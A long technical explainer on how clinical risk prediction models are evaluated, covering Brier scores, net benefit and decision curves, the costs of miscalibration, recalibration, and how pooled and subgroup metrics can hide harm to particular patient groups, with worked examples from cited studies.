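By the ordinary Brier score, the specific test is best, and treating nobody is better than using the sensitive test. But at a threshold of 5%, using the sensitive test is worth 710 more true positives per 10,000 people than using the specific one. Assel and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the Brier score to decide whether to use a model in the clinic, or which of two models to use there. They do not reject it altogether, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

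Flores and colleagues accept that the full range of thresholds is the wrong one to average over, but they shorten the range rather than give up averaging. To limit the Brier score to thresholds from 5% to 20%, they raise every prediction below 5% to 5% and lower every prediction above 20% to 20%. They then calculate the Brier score, subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divide by the width of the range. For a person without the outcome who has a predicted risk of 60%, this gives (0.2² − 0.05²)/0.15 = 0.25. Doctors with thresholds in this range would all have treated the person, and their average regret would be 12.5%, half of that score.

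The limited score ranks the sensitive test first, treating nobody last, and the specific test slightly ahead of treating everyone. That last ranking is wrong at 5% and 10% but right at 20%. Flores and colleagues also reran the four prediction models from the 2017 paper, but that part looks faulty. The model they label well calibrated has a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.139 in the original. It also does worse than the model that underestimates risk, which can't happen to a model with correct risks in a simulation of a million patients.

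Their real-data example concerns tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, for which experts have proposed risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. They compared three ordinary models with one they had adjusted for decisions at 2%. The adjusted model had a much worse Brier score than the others (0.0415 against 0.0263) and a lower AUC than the best of them (0.591 against 0.606). But between 1.66% and 3%, its limited Brier score was the best by about 18%.

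An average still depends on how the thresholds within the range are weighted. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* criticizes equal weights because more clinicians prefer thresholds in the middle of a range than at its ends. Flores and colleagues reply that experts can usually name the ends of a range but find it hard to describe a whole distribution. They also assume that a missed case is equally bad at every threshold, and that treatment is equally burdensome for people with and without the outcome. The average is most useful when decision curves cross within the range, since it shows which model is better overall for a mixed group of patients. A patient who knows their own threshold should still use the curve.

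### Proper measures

A measure is *proper* if no predictions have a better expected score than the true probabilities, and *strictly proper* if all other predictions have a worse one. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper. Net benefit and the AUC are only *semi-proper*, because wrong predictions can score as well as the true probabilities. This happens with net benefit when both put each person on the same side of the threshold, and with the AUC when both rank people in the same order.

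A proper measure can still give a better score to the less useful of two wrong models. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the example of a person whose true risk is 10%. The expected Brier score of a prediction p is 0.09 + (p − 0.1)², which is lowest when p is 10%. A prediction of 0% scores 0.100 and a prediction of 25% scores 0.1125, so 0% has the better score. But a doctor with a treatment threshold of 5% would correctly treat this person after seeing 25%, and would not after seeing 0%.

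An improper measure can rate the correct model below an incorrect one. Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX's predicted risks, which were too low, to fit the women in their data. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, the AUC stayed at 0.911 and net benefit at the 10% threshold was almost unchanged. Accuracy at that threshold fell from 79% to 69%, because more women with benign tumours now had a predicted risk above 10%.

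### The 2025 guidance on performance measures

Guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), assessed 32 measures on two criteria. The first was whether the measure is proper. The second was whether it measures only statistical quality or, if it goes further, weighs false positives and false negatives correctly. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and the F1 score met neither.

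| Advice | Measures |
|---|---|
| Always report | AUC; calibration plot; a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve; a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the outcome |
| Optional | Brier score, log loss and R² measures; single-number summaries of calibration; sensitivity together with specificity |
| Avoid | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and other summaries of correct classification; area under the precision-recall curve; partial AUC; average absolute error |

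Van Calster and colleagues treat the Brier score and log loss as optional because they think separate checks of discrimination and calibration are more informative, though they consider the overall scores convenient for comparing models on the same data. Flores and colleagues would use these scores far more often. They had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half the papers that evaluated yes-or-no predictions, and the AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier score.

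The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of people testing positive who have the disease, so it ignores true negatives. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports that PubMed mentions of F1 rose from fewer than 100 in 2013 to nearly 3,000 in 2023. The paper compares four tests for deciding on a cancer biopsy when 20% of patients have cancer. The test with the highest F1, 60%, misses 40% of the cancers. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 1,111 per 10,000 patients, the same as doing a biopsy on everyone. The test with the highest net benefit, 1,509, finds 99% of the cancers but has an F1 of only 48%.

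A more general version of the score uses a setting, β, to give sensitivity more weight. With β at 3, it ranks the four tests correctly at a prevalence of 20%. At a prevalence of 12.5% and a threshold of 10%, the wrong test scores highest, so a β that works for one group of patients can fail in another where the disease is less common.

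## What a calibration error costs

A miscalibrated model misestimates people's risk, but this does harm only when it leads to a wrong decision. Many calibration errors therefore do almost no harm, while others make a model worse than having no model.

### From one person to a group

Since treating someone whose true risk is r is worth (r − t)/(1 − t) of a true positive, a wrong decision in either direction costs

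|r − t|/(1 − t).

Suppose the threshold is 10% and a woman's true risk is 12%. If the model gives her 8%, she goes untreated and loses 0.022 of a true positive. If it gives her 30%, the error is much larger, but she gets the treatment she should have and loses nothing. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) that the same formula holds for people who share a prediction, with their observed event rate in place of the true risk r. The loss is zero unless the prediction and the observed rate are on opposite sides of the threshold.

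Now suppose a model underestimates everyone's risk by δ near the threshold. People whose true risk is between t and t + δ get a prediction below t and go untreated. Let f(r) be the density of true risks, so that a density of 5 means that each percentage point of risk contains 5% of the group. The loss per person is the sum of the individual losses over this band:

∫ f(r) × (r − t)/(1 − t) dr, from t to t + δ, which is about f(t) × δ²/(2(1 − t)).

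With a density of 5, an error of 2 percentage points and a threshold of 10%, the loss is 5 × 0.0004/1.8 = 0.0011, or 11 true positives per 10,000 people. Counting people gives the same answer, because 1,000 of the 10,000 have a true risk between 10% and 12%, and the average loss among them is 0.011 true positives.

Halving the error to 1 point cuts the loss by three quarters, to 2.8 per 10,000, because half as many people are wrongly left untreated and each loses half as much on average. If the model overestimates risk by δ, the same formula gives the loss from treating people whose true risk is between t − δ and t.

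The approximation assumes that the density hardly changes across the band, so it is inaccurate for large errors. In the one-biomarker example with an AUC of 0.760 and a prevalence of 20%, the density at a risk of 10% is about 3.75. If the actual risk at a prediction of 10% is 15.5%, the formula gives a loss of 63 per 10,000, but the exact loss is 52. If the actual risk is 23%, the formula gives 363, but the exact loss is 231. The formula overestimates both losses because the density is lower at higher risks.

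It also fails when many people have the same risk close to the threshold. In the example with three risk classes, 300 of 1,000 people had a true risk of 6%. With a threshold of 10%, predicting 9.9% for these people doesn't reduce net benefit, but predicting 10.1% reduces it by 133 per 10,000.

### Four kinds of miscalibration

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, studied how miscalibrated a model must be to do harm, meaning that its net benefit is below that of treating everyone or treating no one. They simulated a model with one normally distributed predictor, using 500,000 people for each combination of six AUCs (from 0.57 to 0.998) and three prevalences (1%, 20% and 70%). They first gave everyone the correct risk, then distorted the risks in a controlled way.

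The distortions use an equation that statisticians also use to check calibration:

log-odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds,

where the log-odds of a risk r are ln(r/(1 − r)). Correct predictions have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. There are four ways to depart from this:

- *Overestimation*: the intercept is below 0, so all the predictions are too high.
- *Underestimation*: the intercept is above 0, so all the predictions are too low.
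- *Overfitting*: the slope is below 1, so the predictions are too extreme. Low risks are too low and high risks are too high.
- *Underfitting*: the slope is above 1, so the predictions are too close to the average.

None of these calibration errors changes the AUC. The table shows their effect on net benefit per 10,000 people at an AUC of 0.76 and a prevalence of 20%, calculated from the same distributions. With overfitting and underfitting, the average predicted risk is still correct.

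| Predictions | Intercept or slope | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 and 1 | 1,257 | 138 |
| Overestimated | Intercept −1 | 1,175 | **−411** |
| Underestimated | Intercept 1 | **1,026** | 44 |
| Overfitted | Slope 0.25 | **1,054** | **−97** |
| Underfitted | Slope 2 | 1,180 | 26 |
| Better default policy | | 1,111 (treat all) | 0 (treat none) |

Figures in bold are net benefits below that of the better default, which is either treating everyone or treating no one. At a threshold of 10%, doctors using the underestimated risks treat only people whose true risk is above 23%. Of the people they leave out, 11.1% have the outcome, which is above the threshold, so treating everyone would be better. At a threshold of 50%, only 42% of the people selected by the overestimated risks have the outcome, so treating no one would be better. An overfitted model can do both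 kinds of harm. Van Calster and Vickers consistently found that underestimation did harm at thresholds below the prevalence and overestimation did harm at thresholds above it.

Underfitting reduced net benefit but never did harm. An underfitted model overestimates low risks, so anyone it places below a low threshold has an even lower true risk and is correctly left untreated. It underestimates high risks, so anyone it places above a high threshold has an even higher true risk and is correctly treated. Its only mistakes are ones that the better default policy at that threshold would also make.

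Miscalibration mattered less when discrimination was better. It also mattered less at thresholds near the prevalence, most clearly for overfitting and underfitting, because the predictions change between too low and too high near that point and are correct where they cross. With a slope of 0.25, they cross at a risk of 28%.

A calibration error can also cancel the gain from a new predictor. In one simulated comparison from the previous section, raising the AUC from 0.760 to 0.785 increases net benefit by 40 per 10,000 at a threshold of 10% if both models are well calibrated. If the new model underestimates risk with an intercept of 0.5, so that a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 15.5%, its net benefit falls from 1,297 to 1,251 per 10,000 and the old model is better. With an intercept of 1, it falls to 1,096. The new model's AUC is 0.785 in all three cases.

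### An overfitted model for testicular cancer

Men with testicular cancer that has spread often have surgery after chemotherapy to remove lymph nodes at the back of the abdomen. Some of these nodes contain only benign tissue, and removing those does not benefit the patient. Van Calster and Vickers built a model to estimate the probability of benign tissue, using five predictors and data on 150 men from a Norwegian hospital. They then tested it on 315 men treated in Indiana.

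The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, a value many readers would still consider good. The calibration slope was 0.53, so the model was badly overfitted. At thresholds up to 15%, its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone, and at thresholds from 65% to 90%, it was lower than that of treating no one.

"Treating" here means sparing a man the operation because his nodes are probably benign. Leaving cancer behind is usually worse than an unnecessary operation, so a surgeon would want a high probability of benign tissue before skipping surgery. The harm at thresholds between 65% and 90% is therefore the more worrying part. There, the model would have made surgeons too confident that the tissue was benign, and they would have done better to operate on everyone.

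After recalibration, the model was no longer worse than either default at any threshold. This is a weak test, because the correction came from the same 315 men, but it shows that the harm came from the predicted risks rather than the ranking.

Van Calster and Vickers also cite the NICE version of the Framingham score, which overestimated risk in British patients and was worse than treating no one at thresholds of about 20% and above. Another of their examples is a study of men referred for prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer. One model in that study underestimated risk and did harm at some thresholds below 40.7%, while another overestimated risk and did harm at some thresholds above it.

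### Calibrated overall, wrong in each group

Calibration describes averages, so the people given a risk of 20% can include some at much lower risk and others at much higher risk. If the model overestimates risk in one subgroup and underestimates it in another, the errors can cancel out exactly in the average.

Hoessly uses an example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The model gives each person a risk of either 80% or 20%.

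| Group | People given 80% | People given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10, with a true risk of 40% | 40, with a true risk of 10% |
| Women | 40, with a true risk of 90% | 10, with a true risk of 60% |
| Everyone | 50, with an average risk of 80% | 50, with an average risk of 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, and its net benefit is 3,000 per 10,000 people, compared with 0 for both default policies. But the 10 men it selects have a risk below the threshold, so its net benefit for men is −400 per 10,000, which is worse than treating none. The 10 women it leaves out have a risk above the threshold, so its net benefit for women is 6,400 per 10,000, compared with 6,800 for treating all of them. Ignoring the model and treating every woman and no men would give a net benefit of 3,400 per 10,000 people.

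Recalibrating this model on the whole population would change nothing, since it is already calibrated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues separate the total loss into a part that recalibration can remove and a part due to *grouping loss*, which arises when people with different true risks get the same prediction. The second part matters most when the average risk of those people is close to the threshold. Suppose a model gives 10% to two equally large groups whose true risks are 5% and 15%, and the threshold is 10%. Whether doctors treat all these people or none of them, half the decisions are wrong, and net benefit is 278 per 10,000 people lower than if they treated only the higher-risk group. A race-unaware model can make this error when racial groups with the same prediction have different true risks.

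Real scores can also overestimate risk in one subgroup and underestimate it in another. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* cites a Chinese cohort in which the older American equations overestimated the five-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by 63% in men and underestimated it by 34% in women. If these percentages held at every level of risk, a doctor who treated patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more would treat men whose true risk was as low as 3.1% and leave untreated women whose true risk was as high as 7.5%.

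*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates SCORE2, a European score for ten-year cardiovascular risk. Among women, the score's net benefit at a 3% threshold was 34 per 10,000 higher than that of treating everyone, but among men it was 16 per 10,000 lower. The men it left untreated must therefore have had an event rate above 3%. Wang and colleagues chose this threshold because the results for men and women differ there, so the finding is not evidence against using SCORE2. They suggest that miscalibration may have caused the loss in men, in which case recalibrating the score for men should remove it.

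### Recalibrating a group or moving its cut-off

The usual fix is to fit the intercept and slope from the equation above on the group's own data, then replace each prediction with the corrected one. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does this separately for each diagnosis. Recalibration keeps the order of predictions within a group but can change it across groups. In Hoessly's example, recalibrating by sex would lower the men's 80% to 40% and raise the women's 20% to 60%, which leads to the better policy of treating all the women and none of the men.

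Correcting only the average risk may not be enough. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* compares two methods of recalibrating the older American equations for Chinese men and women. Both methods brought the average predicted risk to within about 4% of the observed rate, and both ranked patients equally well. But the calibration slope was 0.94 in women and 1.0 in men with one method, and only 0.63 and 0.66 with the other, whose predictions remained too extreme.

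A single correction for everyone can also leave errors in some groups. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* tests a model that predicts dangerously low blood sodium in older people. Before recalibration, the model had no net benefit at any threshold. Afterwards, it had a net benefit of about 2 per 10,000 at a threshold of 0.2%, where treating everyone would do harm. But the correction used one intercept for the whole population. Among people aged 65 to 69, among whom the condition is least common, the predicted odds were still about 1.5 times too high.

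Doctors can change the cut-off instead of the predictions. The *calibration curve* c gives the observed event rate c(s) among people with a predicted risk of s. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best cut-off is the prediction at which this curve reaches t, written c⁻¹(t). For the underestimated risks in the table, a true risk of 10% corresponds to a prediction of 3.9%, so doctors with a 10% threshold should treat everyone with a prediction above 3.9%. If the curve never falls as the prediction rises, this gives the same decisions as recalibrating.

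If the benefits and harms of treatment are the same in two groups, the risk threshold t is the same for both. But if the score is miscalibrated, the cut-off that corresponds to t can differ between the groups, and using one cut-off for both would then mean treating them at different true risks.

Pfohl and colleagues use this to define *calibrated net benefit*, the net benefit a score would have if doctors moved the cut-off in this way:

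calibrated NB = TP − FP × t/(1 − t), counting as treated everyone whose predicted risk is at least c⁻¹(t).

The weight on false positives still depends on the threshold t, because miscalibration does not change the benefits and harms of treatment. At a threshold of 10%, all five sets of predictions in the table have a calibrated net benefit of 1,257, but their ordinary net benefits range from 1,026 to 1,257. For each set, the difference between the two measures is the net benefit lost to miscalibration.

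A group's ordinary net benefit measures what happens if doctors use the model as it is, and its calibrated net benefit measures what could happen after recalibration. A hospital that uses the published score with the published cut-off gets only the ordinary net benefit. Wang and colleagues point out that people deciding whether to adopt a model often lack the data to recalibrate it. Pfohl and colleagues, who used calibrated net benefit in a study of statin prescribing, estimated the calibration curve from the same test data they used to calculate net benefit, which tends to make the recalibrated model look slightly too good.

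Millard and colleagues show the possible gain from recalibration by adding an "upper envelope" to the decision curve. At each threshold, it gives the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the score could achieve. In their simulated example, with a prevalence of 20%, recalibration could improve net benefit substantially at thresholds from 10% to 60%.

### Why an average calibration error is a poor guide

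Many papers summarize calibration in one number, the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. It counts errors at every level of risk, including those that change no decision. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well different measures predict the benefit of recalibration, using six language models that detect hate speech, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. The loss formula at the start of this section, applied to an estimated calibration curve, predicted the benefit well, with an r² of 0.88 (1 would be perfect). The expected calibration error and three similar measures predicted it very poorly.

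The expected calibration error is also hard to estimate from limited data. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose *cutoff calibration error* instead. For each interval of predicted risks, one adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions for the people in it and divides by the size of the whole population. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value over all intervals.

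Cutoff calibration error can be estimated reliably, and it limits how much net benefit doctors could gain from any recalibration that keeps people in the same order of risk. The gain is at most twice the error divided by 1 − t, where t is the risk threshold. If the error is 0.001 and the threshold is 10%, recalibration can add no more than 22 per 10,000. But the limit can be far above the real loss. If a model underestimates everyone's risk by 2 points, the limit is 444 per 10,000, while the loss in the example at the start of this section was 11. So a large error doesn't show that the model does harm, though a small one is reassuring.

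### When only the size of the error is known

Sometimes nobody can draw a calibration curve for a group, for example because the model is new to the hospital. For cases where all we know is that the calibration error is at most α, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, choose the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the net benefit lost compared with the best cut-off in hindsight.

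Suppose the treatment threshold is 3% and predictions can be off by up to 5 percentage points. A person with a predicted risk of 2% then has a true risk between 0% and 7%, since a risk can't be negative. The worst case for treating is a true risk of 0%, which is 3 points below the threshold. The worst case for not treating is a true risk of 7%, which is 4 points above it. The cautious choice is therefore to treat, even though the prediction is below the threshold. The two worst cases are equally far from the threshold when the prediction is 1%, so that is the best cut-off. In general, when each prediction can be off by up to α, the result is as follows.

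| Threshold t | Cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Up to α/2 | 0 (treat everyone) |
| From α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| From α to 1 − α | t |
| From 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 (treat no one) |

In the middle range, the cut-off stays at the threshold t, because a predicted risk near t could be too high or too low by the same amount. If predictions can be off by up to 5 percentage points, a doctor with a 10% threshold should change nothing, while one with a 3% threshold should treat more people.

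If α limits only the average error instead of each error, the cut-off again stays at t in the middle range. Outside that range, it moves further towards treating everyone or treating no one. For example, at a threshold of 4% and an average error of up to 5 points, the advice is to treat everyone.

Rothblum and Yona tested this on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. They trained a model without data on which patients had hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds it did worse for them than a default policy. The cautious cut-off for an average error of up to 20 points practically eliminated this harm.

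But with such a large allowance for error, doctors following the rule would treat everyone at thresholds below about 17% and no one above about 83%. Ignoring the model at those thresholds avoids harm but also loses any benefit it had there. Rothblum and Yona saw this loss in another experiment, where a large allowance lowered net benefit considerably when the model had plenty of training data. The rule is useful for a group only if someone has a realistic idea of how wrong the predictions might be.

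*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that acting directly on a model's predictions is the best worst-case policy if they satisfy *decision calibration*, which is much weaker than full calibration. For a yes-or-no treatment, the predictions must be right on average among people above the threshold and, separately, among people below it. A model can meet this condition for the whole population and still fail it for men or for women, as in Hoessly's example, so analysts have to check it in each group.

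## How a better average can leave one group worse off

In the earlier example, replacing an old model with a more accurate one lowered the net benefit for a group of 2,000 people. Suppose this group, group B, is part of a population of 10,000, and the treatment threshold is 10% for everyone. Of the other 8,000 people, group A, 640 will have the outcome. Doctors treat 400 of those 640 when they use the old model and 480 when they use the new one. With either model, they also treat 1,440 people in group A who won't have the outcome.

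The table gives net benefit per 10,000 members of each group, so 480 is a net benefit of 0.048.

| Group | People | Accuracy, old model | Accuracy, new model | Net benefit, old model | Net benefit, new model | Better default policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 300 | 400 | 0 (treat none) |
| B | 2,000 | 68.0% | 81.0% | 1,200 | **900** | 1,111 (treat all) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 76.8% | 80.2% | 480 | 500 | 44 (treat all) |

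Accuracy rises in both groups and overall, and so does overall net benefit. Only group B's net benefit gets worse, dropping below what its members would get if doctors treated all of them without using a model.

Checking each group separately helps only if the measure is the right one. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) recommends that medical models come with a list of their performance by subgroup, similar to a drug's package insert. But if that list used accuracy, it would show group B gaining 13 points, more than any other group.

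### Why the loss disappears from the total

The new model adds 80 true positives and no false positives in group A, but loses the equivalent of 60 true positives in group B. Overall net benefit, measured in true positives, therefore rises by 20, from 480 to 500.

If the threshold is the same for everyone, overall net benefit is always the average of the groups' net benefits, weighted by their sizes:

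NB = (n₁ × NB₁ + n₂ × NB₂)/(n₁ + n₂).

This is because the population's true and false positives are the sums of those in the groups, and the same exchange rate applies to every group. For the new model, the formula gives 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 900 = 500.

On average, a member of group B loses three times as much as a member of group A gains, but group A has four times as many members, so overall net benefit still rises. The new model would be worse overall only if group B made up more than 25% of the population. If group B made up 2%, about the share of Asian participants in the UK Biobank data that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used, overall net benefit would rise by 92 per 10,000. Group B's loss would be easy to miss, because it would lower the overall gain only from 98 to 92.

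The direction of the overall result can therefore depend on who happens to be in the study. One example is SCORE2, which Wang and colleagues, whose paper proves the averaging formula, found better than treating everyone for women but worse for men. With equal numbers of men and women, the score is ahead by 9 per 10,000. In a clinic where more than about 68% of patients were men, treating everyone would be ahead, although the score would perform exactly as before in each sex. If one policy is better in every group, no mix of groups can reverse the result. (All this assumes that a true positive is worth the same in each group, which isn't always so.)

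### Calibration errors that cancel

Averaging net benefit across groups lets one group's gain offset another's loss. Averaging calibration errors can be worse, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out even when both groups lose.

Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 9% for the 8,000 people in group A, where the true figure is 8%, and 16% for the 2,000 people in group B, where it is 20%. The model predicts 720 cases in group A and 320 in group B, and the total of 1,040 matches the number that occur. The 1-point overestimate in the larger group offsets the 4-point underestimate in the smaller one. The harm doesn't cancel, though, because wrong decisions in either group lower net benefit.

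*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the American PREVENT score on 542,848 members of a Californian health system. The table shows the average predicted risk of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure divided by the observed rate, so a value above 1 means the score overestimates risk. The full equation adds blood sugar, a urine test and neighbourhood deprivation.

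| Group | People | Base equation | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Asian | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

If these ratios held at every level of risk, doctors using the base equation with a 10% cut-off would start treating White patients at a true risk of 11.9% and Asian patients at 8.5%.

The base equation's ratio for the whole cohort, weighted by group size and event rate, is about 0.88. A health system that knew only this number might raise everyone's predicted risk by 13% to correct the underestimate. That would be about right for White members, but it would increase the overestimate for Asian members from 18% to about 33%. Switching to the full equation instead improves calibration for Asian members and worsens it for White members.

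The figure for Asian members is itself an average. With the base equation, the ratio ranged from 1.04 among Southeast Asian members other than Vietnamese to 1.39 among Korean members.

### What a pooled AUC measures

When researchers pool several groups to calculate an AUC, many of the pairs they compare mix people from different groups. In the population of 10,000, 43% of pairs are mixed, about half are within group A, and only 7% are within group B.

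A model can therefore get a pooled AUC above 0.5 just by telling the groups apart. If it gave everyone in group A a risk of 8% and everyone in group B a risk of 20%, its pooled AUC would be 0.60, even though it couldn't rank people within either group. It can also get much worse at ranking the members of group B while the pooled AUC barely changes. If the AUC within group B fell by 0.10 and the other comparisons stayed the same, the pooled AUC would fall by 0.007.

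*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. The AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A similar network could identify the system from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia model could have used that information. Knowing the system doesn't help a doctor in either one, since all the doctor's patients are in the same system.

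*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) examines models that detect depression from speech recordings. Predicting depression only from which collection a recording came from gave an AUC of 0.697. When the researchers sampled the collections so that 19% of the people in each had depression, the AUC fell to 0.501, which is no better than chance.

Differences between groups are sometimes real and useful. Older people have more heart attacks, so a score should rank an 80-year-old above a 30-year-old, though a doctor hardly needs a score for that. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, tested QRISK3 on 494,865 British women aged 25 to 84. Its C-statistic, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, was 0.863 overall but only 0.765 at ages 25 to 44, 0.708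 at 45 to 64, 0.641 at 65 to 74 and 0.613 at 75 to 84. Current thresholds in effect recommend a statin for all older people, so for a woman of 80 the score leads to much the same decision as treating everyone.

Calculating the AUC within each group avoids this problem, but it can't detect when a model underestimates risk across a whole group. If a model halved every predicted risk in group B, the AUC within group B would not change, but doctors using the usual cut-off would stop treating many people in that group. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues at Duke University, 2026) therefore proposes a *group-level AUC*, which counts every pair in which at least one person belongs to the group.

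They calculated both versions for PREVENT in 166,088 American patients.

| Group | AUC within the group | Group-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 |

PREVENT ranks Hispanic patients as well as others when it compares them with one another, but less well when it compares them with everyone. For patients with public insurance, it scores much higher when it compares them with everyone than when it compares them with one another. As with the pooled AUC, the higher score can come from pairs of patients from different groups, which can be easy to rank. Ranking those pairs well doesn't help a doctor decide which publicly insured patients to treat.

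The group-level measure also seems unstable. The same paper's version for events over time reverses both findings. The group-level figure for public insurance is lower than the within-group figure (0.630 against 0.683), and the group-level figure for Hispanic patients is higher than for others (0.841 against 0.775). The paper's main text gives no reason for the reversal. Wang, Hong and colleagues warn that the measure does not assess calibration and suggest combining it with a utility analysis. Within-group calibration and net benefit would reveal the halved risks in group B more directly.

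### Choosing a model for each group

A health service might accept all this and still adopt the new model for everyone, because it is responsible for the whole population and the new model is worth 20 more true positives per 10,000 people. This is a serious argument if the service has to use one model for everyone, since keeping the old one would spare group B a loss of 60 true positives but deny group A a gain of 80. How to weigh gains for some people against losses for others is a moral question that net benefit can't settle.

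But the service usually has more than two options, and some of them raise the total further.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model for everyone | 300 | 1,200 | 480 |
| New model for everyone | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| New model for A, treat all of B | 400 | 1,111 | 542 |
| New model for A, old model for B | 400 | 1,200 | 560 |

Using the better model for each group raises the total by 80 per 10,000, four times as much as giving everyone the new model, and neither group loses. Even if the old model were no longer available, treating everyone in group B would be better than using the new model there. Since the total is a weighted sum of the groups' net benefits, it is highest when each group's net benefit is as high as possible. So even someone who cares only about the total should look at each group's results. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that choosing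 the best option for each group also does the most for the worst-off group.

Recalibrating the new model for group B may be another option. Since 12.3% of the people it leaves untreated in that group have the outcome, it must underestimate their risk. If recalibration worked well, the new model would do at least as well as treating everyone in group B, and perhaps better than the old model.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, compared models that use characteristics such as age and sex with simpler ones that don't. In data on 1,152 people screened for sleep apnea, adding age and sex reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised it from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60. With the usual type of model, they found that in four of six clinical datasets at least one group would have had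 significantly fewer errors with the simpler model or with the predictions meant for another group. These are error rates, so they don't show how many groups lost net benefit.

One cause is that the usual model adds one fixed amount for being young and another for being female, which gives young women the wrong risk if the two characteristics interact. Another is that developers tend to pick the model with the best overall score, which favours the largest group. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever model is best for it: the simpler one, one that uses group characteristics, or one trained on that group alone. None of these is always best. In one dataset, training separate models increased the error by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. A model trained on one small group has little data to learn from, and picking the best of several models on a small sample makes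 the chosen model look better than it is.

Separate models may also be unnecessary. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues predicted diabetes, separate models for each ethnic group performed about as well as a single model with ethnicity as an input. Either approach requires the doctor to know and use the patient's group, which raises legal and ethical objections for characteristics such as race.

The argument for choosing group by group also assumes that there is enough treatment for everyone selected. In the example, using the best model for each group means treating 2,760 people, compared with 2,300 if the new model is used for everyone. If there were only 2,300 places, doctors could treat more people in group B only by treating fewer in group A, and the policy best for group B might no longer have the highest total.

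## Why gaps in metrics between groups are not gaps in benefit

Sensitivity, the false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome who get treated) and the AUC almost always differ between groups. These gaps appear even when everyone in both groups gets the decision that is best for them, so a gap alone doesn't show that the model serves one group worse, though many people take it as evidence of that. Computer scientists have developed training methods to close the gaps, but closing them can leave both groups worse off.

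### Right decisions, unequal metrics

The argument has three premises.

1. *Correct risks.* The model gives each person their true risk, so it is calibrated in every group.
2. *Equal utilities.* The four utilities a, b, c and d are the same in both groups, and so is the threshold t.
3. *One rule.* Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above t and nobody else, whichever group the person belongs to.

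No policy based on the same information can give either group a higher net benefit than treating exactly the people whose true risk is above t. This holds whatever the mix of high- and low-risk people in each group, but sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUC all depend on that mix.

Suppose groups X and Y have 1,000 members each, and the threshold is 10%.

| True risk | People in X | With the outcome | People in Y | With the outcome |
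|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 |

Doctors treat 100 people in X and 300 in Y, which gives the following results.

| Measure | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 24% |
| Share of treated people who have the outcome | 20% | 27% |
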